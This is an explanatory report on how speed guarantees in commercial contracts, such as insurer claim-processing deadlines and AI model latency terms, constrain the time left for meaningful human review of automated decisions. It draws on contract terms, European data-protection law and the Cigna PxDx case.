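# Speed guarantees in commercial contracts and their effect on human review of automated decisions

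## What a speed guarantee promises

A speed guarantee is a contract term in which a vendor promises to make decisions within a set time or in a set volume, usually with a penalty for falling short. Insurers, retailers and government agencies hire vendors to decide whether to pay a claim, approve a treatment or give a refund. Software now makes or drafts many of these decisions, and a person often checks the result before it takes effect. Because this check takes time, a speed guarantee might lead vendors to drop it.

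### Who has a contract with whom

For example, a hospital might ask a patient's health insurer to approve two weeks of inpatient rehabilitation after her stroke. The insurer forwards the request to a vendor it hires to handle such requests. The vendor's software compares her medical record with the insurer's coverage criteria and drafts a denial. A nurse who works for the vendor reads the draft and either signs it or changes it.

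Three contracts connect these four parties. The policyholder has a policy with the insurer, the insurer has a services agreement with the vendor, and the vendor employs the nurse or pays her by the case. The speed guarantee is in the services agreement. The policyholder is the affected person, the one the decision is about, but she has no contract with the vendor or the nurse. She usually cannot enforce the guarantee, and nobody needed her consent to it.

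Contract chains vary in practice. Under the State of Montana's *Third Party Administration Contract for Medical Claims Administration*, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the state paid for its employees' care itself and hired Health Care Service Corporation (HCSC), the parent of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Montana, only as a vendor to administer the claims. HCSC needed the state's written permission to subcontract work and was as responsible for a subcontractor's mistakes as for its own. If an employee's dispute went to an outside reviewer, HCSC passed the $700 fee on to the state.

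When a vendor misses a speed target, any penalty it pays goes to the buyer. The North Carolina State Health Plan's *Third Party Administrative Services* (2026), a request for proposals whose terms become the contract once the plan accepts a bid, lets the plan cut the vendor's fees for late work. The cut doesn't change the vendor's obligations to members and doctors. If the vendor pays claims late, the plan recovers part of a fee, but the guarantee gives nothing to the members whose claims were late.

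### The argument

The worry about speed guarantees is easiest to test as a chain of numbered steps:

1. Human review of a decision takes time.
2. The contract rewards measured speed, or takes money away for missing it.
3. Buyers seldom measure the quality of review or pay for it.
4. So vendors remove the review, or shorten it until it can no longer change much.
5. This loses something worth keeping.

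"Review" here means a check by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the decision. A signature from someone who lacks any one of these does not count.

Any of the steps could fail. Review takes time, but a few minutes may not matter when the deadline is three days. A vendor under pressure can hire more reviewers instead of giving each one less time, so step 4 follows only if the vendor finds the extra staff too expensive. Step 5 holds only if reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delay, which nobody can establish by reading contracts. Contracts do show much of steps 2 and 3, namely what buyers measure and how much money depends on it.

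### Service levels and service credits

A service level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets measurable performance targets and the remedy for missing them. In the SLA for its online services, Microsoft (2025) defines a service level as a performance metric that it agrees to meet, and a service credit as the percentage of the customer's fees that it gives back after approving the customer's claim. The credit is based on fees and need not reflect the harm to the customer. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud must claim the credit within 60 days, it cannot exceed the month's fees for the service, and it does not cover losses that the customer or its end users suffer. Microsoft also makes credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for poor performance.

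Other buyers bargain for more. In the UK government's *Schedule 10 (Service Levels)*, part of a standard mid-tier contract, the credit is also the buyer's exclusive financial remedy, but this limit no longer applies if the supplier has exceeded its cap on credits in the past twelve months, missed the target by more than a set threshold, or wilfully defaulted. Maryland DoIT's *Call/Center Services 2025 Task Order Service Level Agreements*, the terms on which state agencies hire call centers, caps the credits at 10% of the monthly charges and describes them as liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance as an estimate of loss. The label matters because courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish.

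Some targets carry no credit. One UK government contract sets service levels and schedules daily or weekly reviews of them, but states that service penalties do not apply. A vendor may still work hard to meet such a target, since the buyer who reads the figures also decides whether to renew. Where credits do exist, the vendor can face other consequences too. The North Carolina State Health Plan can order a corrective action plan, publish the vendor's name with the reason for the sanction, or end the contract. The credit is therefore the least a vendor stands to lose by missing a target, and a small one is weak evidence that the vendor is under little pressure.

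### Four measures of speed

"Fast" can mean at least four things, and a contract may guarantee only one of them. Suppose the request for the stroke patient arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, under a contract that allows 72 hours, and the nurse signs the decision at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

| Measure | What it counts | In the stroke patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time a system takes to answer one request | 6 seconds for the software to draft the denial |
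| Turnaround time | The time from receipt of the case to the decision, including waiting | 54 hours |
| Handle time | The time a worker spends on one case, without the waiting | 4 minutes |
| Throughput | The number of cases decided in a given period | 105 cases in the nurse's seven-hour shift |

Four minutes is less than 0.1% of the 72-hour limit. The nurse could spend forty minutes on this patient and the decision would still be on time. But at that pace she would finish ten cases in a shift instead of 105, and the rest would wait. A turnaround guarantee puts pressure on reviewers through the backlog of cases, so the pressure depends on how many reviewers the vendor employs.

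A throughput guarantee can put more direct pressure on reviewers. If the vendor promises a hundred decisions per reviewer per shift, reviewers have an average of 4.2 minutes for each decision, however complex the cases are. A latency guarantee on the software does not limit review time, because the reviewer starts after the software has produced its answer. But if the contract measures latency up to the final decision, the limit includes review time, and a ten-second limit would leave no time for human review.

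Software engineers use two of these words in a slightly narrower sense. In Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models, latency is the response time of each call, while throughput is the number of tokens per minute across the whole system. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

### Averages, maximums and percentiles

A target also needs a rule for combining the times of many cases, such as an average, a maximum or a percentile. If a vendor decides nine patients' cases in an hour each and a tenth patient's in 63 hours, its average is 7.2 hours. It has met an average target of eight hours, a maximum of 72 hours, and a target of deciding 90% of cases within one hour, even though the tenth patient waited more than two and a half days.

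The choice of rule affects how much time reviewers can give to hard cases. Under an average, the vendor must make up for a long case by hurrying others. A maximum sets the same limit for every case, easy or hard. A percentile target, such as 95% within 14 days, lets five cases in a hundred run over without penalty. A vendor could use that allowance for the cases where a reviewer most needs to think, or to cover a staffing shortage. Once a case has missed a percentile target, the vendor has no further reason to hurry, because a case one day late counts the same as a case a hundred days late. The North Carolina State Health Plan tries to guard against this by asking for weekly counts of claims older than 30, 60 and 90 days.

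A time limit that a contract calls a maximum can work as a percentile target. For example, the State of New Jersey requires a call-center contractor to maintain a "maximum time-to-answer of 2 minutes", but it deducts $2,500 only if 10% or more of the month's calls exceed that limit, and $5,000 if 30% or more do.

The measuring period matters as much as the target time. The State of Montana required HCSC to answer members' calls within an average of 30 seconds over a whole year. *Performance Standards and Guarantees*, from a 2026 tender by North Dakota's public employee retirement system (NDPERS), also sets a 30-second average, but the vendor loses $1,000 for each month in which the average is higher. If call volume were the same every month, a vendor on the Montana terms could keep callers waiting an average of three minutes in one month and still meet the guarantee, provided the other eleven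 months averaged about 16 seconds.

### When the clock runs, and what stops it

Most claims guarantees count only some claims. The State of Montana counted only "process ready" claims, for which HCSC already had the correct coding, the medical records and the eligibility data. NDPERS counts "clean" claims, the usual industry term for the same idea. One exhibit to a State of Alaska plan contract uses both approaches, with a target of 90% of all submitted claims within 14 calendar days and another of 90% of clean claims within 15. The second target is much easier to meet because it excludes claims that need corrections or more information.

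This filter helps careful review because a reviewer can write to the hospital for a missing record without hurting the vendor's measured performance. But it also gives the vendor a reason to find claims incomplete, and the excluded claims, which are probably the ones that most need a person, have no speed guarantee. NDPERS has a similar exclusion for phone calls. Its vendor must resolve 95% of inquiries during the first call, but appeals, billing errors and escalations (cases that staff pass upward) do not count. Under that target, staff do not have to rush an escalated case, but they also have no deadline for finishing it.

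Some contracts let the clock pause. California's state telecommunications contracts list "stop clock conditions" for repairs. Verizon's *Service Level Agreements Category 27* (2021), which covers contact-center services, lists the customer's failure to return a technician's call as one such condition. The terms NTT (2021) accepted for internet telephony allow only listed conditions to stop the clock and require the contractor to record when each pause starts and ends. These rules concern broken equipment, but a buyer of automated decisions could similarly stop the clock while a person reviews a case.

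Speed guarantees also differ in what ends the wait. Maryland DoIT measures the average speed of answer from when a call enters the queue until a live agent picks up, so a recorded voice doesn't count as an answer. The companion target, 85% of calls within 20 seconds, excludes every call handled entirely by the automated menu, whether the caller got what they needed or gave up. The State of New Jersey asks its contractor to "respond to all chat messages within 30 seconds", and an instant automatic reply would meet that requirement as worded.

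North Carolina State Health Plan closes this gap for one kind of message. Its vendor must respond within 24 hours to inquiries from plan staff or the attorney general's office, and "An automated acknowledge email is not considered a response". The response need not resolve the matter, but it must set out the steps that will. State of Montana was looser about problems that the state itself raised. HCSC had two business days to acknowledge a problem. It had to resolve 85% of such problems within five business days of acknowledging them, so waiting until the second day to acknowledge a problem also pushed back the deadline for resolving it.

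### What public contracts put at risk

State employee health plans are a good place to look for real figures, because they publish terms that private insurers usually keep confidential. Three of them set these guarantees for claims:

| Plan | Speed target | At risk for speed | Accuracy targets with money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State Health Plan | 98% of claims paid within 30 days | 0.5% of administrative fees | Three, at 99% each; 0.5% of fees for each |
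| State of Montana | 96% of process-ready claims decided within 14 days | 1% of the administrative fee | One, 98% of claims at the correct amount; 2% of the fee |
| NDPERS | 95% of clean claims processed within 14 days | $12,500 a year | Three, at 99%, 98% and 95%; $12,500 a year for each |

In every row, the buyer attached more money to accuracy than to speed, which is evidence against the view that buyers pay for speed and ignore quality. Montana went further by counting a claim as on time only if HCSC had decided it without a financial error.

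It does not refute step 3 of the argument, though, because accuracy of payment is different from quality of review. A payment audit checks whether the claim was paid at the right amount under the plan's rules. The North Carolina State Health Plan calculates payment accuracy by dividing the claims with correct benefit dollars by the claims *paid* in the sample. That formula excludes any claim the vendor wrongly denied, because it was never paid, though one of the other two accuracy measures might still detect the error. North Carolina and Montana both require regular figures on appeals, but their schedules of performance guarantees attach no money to how many denials are overturned on appeal, whether a person looked at a denial before it went out, or how long that person took. So step 3 holds in a narrow form. These buyers do pay for accuracy, but of a kind that a fully automatic system could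 deliver.

Outside the claims rows, speed guarantees outnumber the others. North Carolina labels 22 of its 32 ongoing guarantees "Timeliness" and ten "Accuracy". One of the ten, the "EDI load rate", requires 98% of electronic enrollment records to load into the vendor's system without manual intervention, with 0.5% of fees at risk. A record that a person has to handle therefore counts against the target. Enrollment records are not decisions about treatment, and few people would want a clerk to retype them, but the clause shows how a buyer can write a preference for automation into a performance target.

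Results from Nevada's public employee plan (PEBP) are mixed on whether such targets constrain the companies that agree to them. PEBP's *FY25 Q2 UMR Performance Guarantees* compares the work of UMR, the plan's administrator, with its targets. UMR had to answer 98% of requests for approval before treatment within five business days, and it answered 99.9% and 100% on time in the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. It also had to complete 95% of claim adjustments within about a week, and it missed that target by half a percentage point to two points in three of the four quarters of fiscal 2024. The near-perfect approval scores could mean that five days is generous or that UMR organized its reviewers around the target, but the scores alone don't show which.

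### Guarantees of model speed

When a vendor builds its product on another company's AI model, the contract between them adds its own speed terms. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells throughput in advance. For the older model GPT-4.1, 30,000 input tokens per minute cost $110 a day, with a 30-day minimum. The latency commitment for that model is "99% > 80 tokens per second". According to a footnote, OpenAI calculates this from the median request in each five-minute window. On the natural reading, the median must exceed 80 tokens per second in 99% of windows, so nearly half the requests in any window may be slower.

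Microsoft measures speed differently for customers who reserve capacity. It computes the average speed in each minute and pays a 10% credit if fewer than 99% of the month's minutes reach the target. In a 30-day month, the model can miss the target for 432 of the 43,200 minutes, a little over seven hours, before Microsoft owes anything. Microsoft also counts only the tokens after the first one, so the measure excludes a long pause before the model begins to answer, even though a waiting customer would notice it.

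These guarantees do not by themselves put pressure on human review. An AI company that promises 80 tokens per second has kept its promise once the draft is complete, and the vendor may then let a nurse spend an hour reviewing it. But if the software takes six seconds and the whole case takes two days, nearly all the time left to cut is in the queue and the human review.

### Deadlines set by law, and speeds that bind nobody

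Some deadlines apply whatever the contract says. The clearest example in US health insurance is prior authorization, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, issued a rule whose deadlines took effect in January 2026. It gives privately run Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programs and the children's program CHIP 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide any other. The rule does not cover drugs, and its deadlines do not apply to insurers on the federal marketplace. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the time runs from when the request is received. According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a payer can extend the seven days to as many as 14 in total, and state law can shorten the 72 hours.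 Medicare's WISeR model, which pays private vendors to screen treatment requests, has its own deadlines.

Prompt-payment statutes set similar deadlines for paying for care that the patient has already had. An insurer typically has a fixed number of days to pay a complete claim and owes interest after that. The interest normally goes to the doctor, hospital or policyholder who was kept waiting, whereas a service credit goes to the buyer. The North Carolina State Health Plan requires a monthly report of the interest paid on late claims, alongside its own 30-day guarantee.

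The distinction matters because it is easy to blame a contract for pressure that comes from a statute. If the stroke patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan and her request is urgent, the law gives the insurer 72 hours to decide. A vendor contract that repeats the 72-hour limit adds a financial penalty to a duty the insurer already had, and removing the clause would not extend the nurse's legal deadline. If the contract instead requires a decision within 24 hours, the speed guarantee is responsible for the shorter deadline as well as the penalty.

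Advertised speeds promise even less. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, a price list for quicker processing, offers "up to 2.5x faster speeds" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which commits the company to no minimum. The same page lists a latency SLA of 80 tokens per second for that model. For GPT-6 and every later model, the latency column has only a dash, although customers pay a premium for the speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* confirms that GPT-6 Astra has no latency SLA, and adds that for earlier models eligible enterprise agreements "may provide service credits" when OpenAI misses its targets. Microsoft's *Priority processing* lists a "latency target" of 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, twice what OpenAI commits to for the same model. Vendors put such numbers in their own advertising and tenders. A vendor that builds on GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode and guarantees its buyer a decision in seconds has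 no matching latency guarantee from OpenAI, and has to bear the cost itself if the model is slow.

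## What makes a human review meaningful

A reviewer needs authority, information, competence, time and freedom from pressure to agree with the software. Most of these requirements come from European data protection law, where regulators and courts have had to distinguish real human involvement from token involvement because different rules apply to each. American insurers are subject to different laws, but the European tests are specific enough to serve as a general definition.

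### The legal definitions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European regulators' 2018 guidelines on the article, which state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

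In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As AEPD summarizes the ruling, a company that generates a score about someone has itself made an automated decision if another company relies decisively on the score. A vendor that scores insurance claims therefore can't assume that the decision belongs to the insurer just because the insurer's employee signs it.

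The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act barely defines "meaningful". It requires people to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also lets ministers decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether human involvement in particular kinds of case is meaningful. A future government could use that power to decide whether a ten-second check is enough.

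*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more detail on what makes human review of automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. The reviewer should consider the decision while they can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should do this every time they make a decision about someone. The ICO specifies when the reviewer must step in but sets no minimum review time.

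Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, which *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats as a step beyond the GDPR. But the ability to stop a system is of limited use to reviewers who have no time to work out whether they should, and Article 14 does not set a minimum review time either.

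### Authority, evidence and competence

Authority is the easiest part to check. The nurse reviewing the stroke patient's case has it if she can approve the rehabilitation herself, but not if her screen only lets her confirm the denial or correct its wording, however senior she is. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize UK students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, treats this as symbolic oversight.

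The nurse also needs to see more than the software's conclusion. If she gets only a summary of the patient's record, she can check whether the denial follows from the summary, but not whether the software overlooked a physiotherapist's note. AEPD therefore includes data the system never considered, if the reviewer thinks it matters to the case.

To review competently, the nurse must know enough about stroke recovery to disagree with the software on medical grounds, and enough about the software to know where it tends to go wrong. According to the EDPS, people who feel unqualified to challenge a system on complex or specialized data often defer to its apparent expertise. Such reviewers will seldom overrule the software, even though they have the power to do so.

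### Time and pressure

AEPD gives the clearest example of how workload can prevent a meaningful review. A reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read about 21 pages a minute for eight hours. That allows 4.8 minutes per report, slightly more than the four minutes the nurse spends on the stroke patient. Four minutes might be enough for a three-page file, but if the patient's hospital record runs to 100 pages, the nurse can only search it or trust the software's summary.

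Philosophers and computer scientists have separately drawn up a similar list of conditions, though it has no separate entry for time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier analysis by Sterz and others, who argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Time seems to matter because these conditions depend on it, and the amount a reviewer needs varies with the case. A nurse with four minutes to review a thick file lacks knowledge of the case, and after her hundredth case she may be too tired to use what she knows.

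Pressure on a reviewer can come from outside the case. AEPD mentions employers that limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or make her worse off for disputing them. EDPS adds that a reviewer may fear the consequences if she overrides the system and it later proves right. A time target can add to this pressure even when nobody intends it. Agreeing with a draft takes one click, while disagreeing usually means writing reasons, so each disagreement leaves a reviewer with a quota less time for her other cases.

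EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these concerns into items an organization can check, including a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and the authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. EDPS offers the list for self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance.

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS defines human involvement as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the decisions. That's a reasonable goal but a poor test of a single review. If the software was right about the stroke patient, even an excellent reviewer could not have improved the decision. An auditor can check in each case whether the nurse was able to catch an error, even when there was none.

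### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human involvement in the companies' decisions was more than symbolic. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the findings before it acted. The employees, who worked in Kraków, did not hear from the drivers first. The court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. A lower court had accepted the same involvement as real in 2021, so judges can disagree about how much involvement is enough. In the Ola case, the Amsterdam courts treated penalties that software deducted from drivers' pay as solely automated decisions.

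These rulings put the burden of proof on the company. Uber named a team and a procedure, but the appeal court found that insufficient. A vendor that relies on a nurse's signature would also need some record of what she looked at and what she was free to do.

Regulators sometimes find that no human reviewed a decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (about $966 million), mainly over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, attributes the finding against Uber to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and its spokesperson said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension (Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*).

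### Four forms of oversight

Companies tend to use "human oversight" for any human check of an automated decision, but when the check happens makes a large difference to the affected person.

| Form | When the person acts | Cases covered | Effect on a wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | Before the decision takes effect | Every case | Can prevent it |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | While the system runs | Cases the monitor notices or the system flags | Can prevent it if the monitor notices in time |
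| Sampling | Afterwards | A chosen share | Can reveal it, but helps the patient only if someone reopens her case |
| Appeal | Afterwards, at the affected person's request | Cases that people contest | Can reverse it after a delay |

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the organization is making the decision, from "human intervention", the review that someone can demand after a solely automated decision. The organization must act on such a demand within a month, and can take two more months if the request is complex. That might be tolerable for a disputed refund, but a stroke patient who needs rehabilitation this week would get little from a reversal in a month's time.

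An organization can learn about its system by sampling decisions. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. An auditor who followed that advice would find the wrongful denials that North Carolina's payment-accuracy formula leaves out. But the ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement or as the intervention that people can demand, because most people's cases are never checked and nobody can request a check.

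A company may also believe it reviews every case when it reviews only some. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers told it that their managers made the final decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager who was trained to review every score, yet studied the candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the red candidates had received a solely automated decision, even though a manager had clicked the button. The same problem could arise in insurance if reviewers look closely only at the cases that the software recommends approving.

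EPIC, a US privacy group, has warned the ICO that its approach creates a loophole, because a company could avoid the rules by having a person press a button. The recruitment case study suggests that the ICO would not accept a click alone. EPIC is still right that companies have an incentive to claim meaningful involvement, since doing so frees them from the duties that come with automated decisions, and outsiders usually cannot see how the reviewer worked.

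### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known test of these distinctions is PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on it in 2023. The software checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

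Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without seeing patient files. One described signing 50 at a time in ten seconds. The number of denials also suggests that reviews were very short, however Cigna measured the 1.2-second average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had about 9.5 seconds for each claim.

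Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors" and made a detailed reply:

- PxDx only matches billing codes against Cigna's published coverage policies, using simple sorting technology that is more than a decade old and involves no AI.
- It runs after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and most patients owe nothing extra because a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill them for the denied service.
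- It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, and the denials are less than 1% of all its claims.
- The doctor who ordered the test can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, or appeal.
- Medicare's administrators and other insurers use similar processes. Cigna goes further, because its medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor.
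- Savings go to Cigna's clients, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna (2023) repeated the main points in a press release that July. Much of this is a fair defense of automation. If the 94% figure held during those two months, Cigna used PxDx to pay roughly 4.7 million claims without anyone having to look at them, and few patients would want a doctor to study every vitamin D test before the laboratory was paid. A wrong code is also a clerical problem that a clinic can often fix with a corrected claim.

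The reply is weaker on the denials. Cigna maintains that its medical directors review mismatched claims, but Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that the claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna did refuse on those grounds when it told Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, that his $350 vitamin D test was "not medically necessary", in a letter signed by a medical director. The test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

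Cigna's doctors had the competence, and presumably the authority, to approve a claim, but by the former employees' accounts they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor could at most confirm that two codes did not match, which the software had already established. The original denials therefore seem to have involved no review of the individual case, rather than a bad review in which someone considered the case and got it wrong. Van Terheyden's first appeal is a better candidate for a bad review, since the second doctor did refer to his records.

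Cigna could object that its staff made the medical judgment earlier, when they wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses. The ICO's draft gives this some support, because it distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But the ICO also says that designing a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, and medical necessity, unlike card acceptance, depends on the individual. It would have been more honest to tell patients that software had rejected the claim over a code, without a doctor's signature, and to make a human check easy to get. That might not have been lawful, however, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

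Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves, and that Cigna's PxDx system made it cheap enough to deny claims the company used to pay. PxDx therefore isn't evidence that speed guarantees destroy review. The monthly scorecards Cigna used to track its doctors' speed are more relevant to speed targets.

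### Four invented cases

PxDx fails on almost any definition. Cases nearer the line show better what the definition requires.

Suppose a nurse has forty minutes for every case and agrees with the software 500 times in a row. She might be approving cases without checking them, or the software might be very good. If she catches every error and the errors are independent, the chance of 500 straight agreements is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, when the software is wrong 1% of the time, and about 61% when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Her record is therefore strong evidence that she misses errors at the first rate and little evidence at the second, and nobody can learn the software's error rate from her record. The Dutch data protection authority recommends tracking how often reviewers reject the software's outcome, but only as a starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on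 meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. EDPS suggests testing reviewers more directly by putting deliberate errors in their queues and seeing whether they find them.

A quick review can still be meaningful, because the definition concerns the time a reviewer could have spent. Suppose a specialist has an hour to review a request, sees a scan that plainly meets every criterion, and approves it in ten seconds. Her review is meaningful. A colleague with a ten-second limit might approve the same request just as correctly, but his review would not be meaningful, because he would have had to decide a hard case in ten seconds too. Quick approvals are also easier to defend than quick denials, since one page can prove that a patient meets a criterion, but a reviewer has to go through the file to conclude that nothing in it does.

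A batch sign-off usually fails because the signer never considers the individuals in the batch. The exception is when the same question decides every case. If a hospital's billing system sends the same 50 claims twice, a clerk who confirms the duplication can reject the second set together without opening the patient files. But if an insurer denies 50 claims for vitamin D tests as medically unnecessary, whether the test was necessary is a separate question for each patient.

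The hardest case is a vendor that makes 10,000 decisions with software and has an expert audit 2% of them, spending forty minutes on each. The 200 audits take 133 hours, which would allow only 48 seconds per case if divided among all 10,000. The audit could easily be the better use of that time. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the expert should find about ten errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly three percentage points and perhaps to spot a pattern the vendor can fix. But about 490 of the 500 wrong decisions will stand unless the vendor finds and corrects them. The audit is good oversight of the system, but 98% of the affected people get no review of their own case.

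### What time can show

A very short logged time can prove that nobody reviewed a complicated file, as with a medical denial signed in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of meaningful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, or may have read every page and then deferred to the software anyway.

Average review times are even weaker evidence of meaningful review. The stroke patient's nurse decides 105 cases in seven hours, an average of four minutes each. She might spend four minutes on every case regardless of difficulty, or one minute on each of 95 simple cases and 32.5 minutes on each of the other ten. The average is the same either way, but the second pattern could be very good practice if she picks the right ten. To tell which pattern she follows, a buyer would have to compare the time she spends on each denial with the length of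 the file, then check whether she catches the planted errors.

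## How much review time a speed guarantee leaves

Whether a speed guarantee leaves enough time for human review depends on how many reviewers the vendor employs, how the contract measures speed, and how long cases wait for a free reviewer. The examples below show how tight each limit is, using simple arithmetic with an invented vendor and invented numbers.

### Reviewers and caseload

Suppose the vendor receives 150 cases an hour and employs 12 reviewers. Together they have 720 minutes of working time in each hour, which is 4.8 minutes per case if nobody ever pauses. If they spend 85% of the shift on cases, they have about 4.1 minutes for each. In general,

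minutes per case = 60 × reviewers × share of time spent on cases ÷ cases per hour

The deadline does not appear in this formula, so a vendor with 72 hours to decide each case has the same 4.1 minutes per case as a vendor with one hour. To give every case 40 minutes, either vendor would need 100 reviewers who spend all their working time on review, or about 118 who spend 85% of it.

A long deadline can hide a shortage of reviewers for a while. If 150 cases arrive every hour and each review takes five minutes, 12 reviewers on duty around the clock can clear at most 144 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by six cases every hour. New cases would start to run late within a day under a one-hour deadline, but only after about 72 days under a 72-hour deadline. At that point the vendor has to hire more reviewers, rush the ones it has, or let the software decide some cases alone.

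### Percentile targets

Suppose the contract requires 95% of decisions within ten seconds, and the clock keeps running during review. Every reviewed case is then late, so at most 5% of decisions can go to a person, or 1% under a 99% target. If the software itself is too slow in 2% of cases, the 95% target leaves only 3% for human review. Hiring more reviewers does not raise these limits, because every reviewed case would still be late.

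The remaining reviews can be thorough. Five percent of 150 cases an hour is 7.5, so five fully occupied reviewers could spend forty minutes on each. A percentile target in seconds limits how many people get a review but not how long each review lasts, because a late case counts the same however late it is.

Whether 5% is enough depends on how many cases need a human reviewer. The US insurer Select Health reports that in 2025 it denied 1,825 of 26,005 non-urgent prior authorization requests for its Medicaid members, or 7%. If it had promised to decide 95% of all requests in seconds, it could have sent only about 1,300 to a reviewer, and software alone would have made at least 525 of the denials. The number would probably be higher, because some of the 1,300 reviews would have gone to draft denials that reviewers then reversed.

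The cap no longer applies if a review fits within the time limit. *How organizations design and govern SLA, remedies, and vendor risk*, a guide for buyers from the background-checking company AuthBridge, suggests targets for the median and 90th-percentile completion times, with service credits for missing them. AuthBridge measures these times in days, so a person can do the check on time. *SLA and Uptime*, from the identity-checking company iDenfy, says that its software processes data in 0.02 seconds and approves about 89% of customers automatically, while a manual review takes at most three minutes. Three minutes may well be enough to compare a face with a passport photo. iDenfy's service credits cover only the availability of its systems, so it owes no credit for a slow review.

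### Average targets

Under an average target, fast machine decisions can offset slow human ones. Suppose the software takes 2 seconds, a reviewed case takes 600 seconds, and the contract sets an average of 30 seconds. If *h* is the share of cases that go to a person, the vendor meets the target when

2(1 − *h*) + 600*h* ≤ 30

This gives *h* ≤ 28/598, or about 4.7%. Making the machine decision instant would raise this cap only to 5%, but cutting the review from ten minutes to one would let the vendor send 48% of cases to a person.

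The target in effect gives the vendor an average of 28 extra seconds per case. That is enough for a ten-minute review of one case in 21 or a one-minute review of nearly half. An average target therefore encourages shorter reviews as well as fewer of them, and a vendor that wants to advertise a high rate of human review has a reason to choose one-minute reviews. Time spent waiting for a reviewer also counts toward the average. If each reviewed case waited twenty minutes before its ten-minute review, the vendor could review at most 1.6% of cases.

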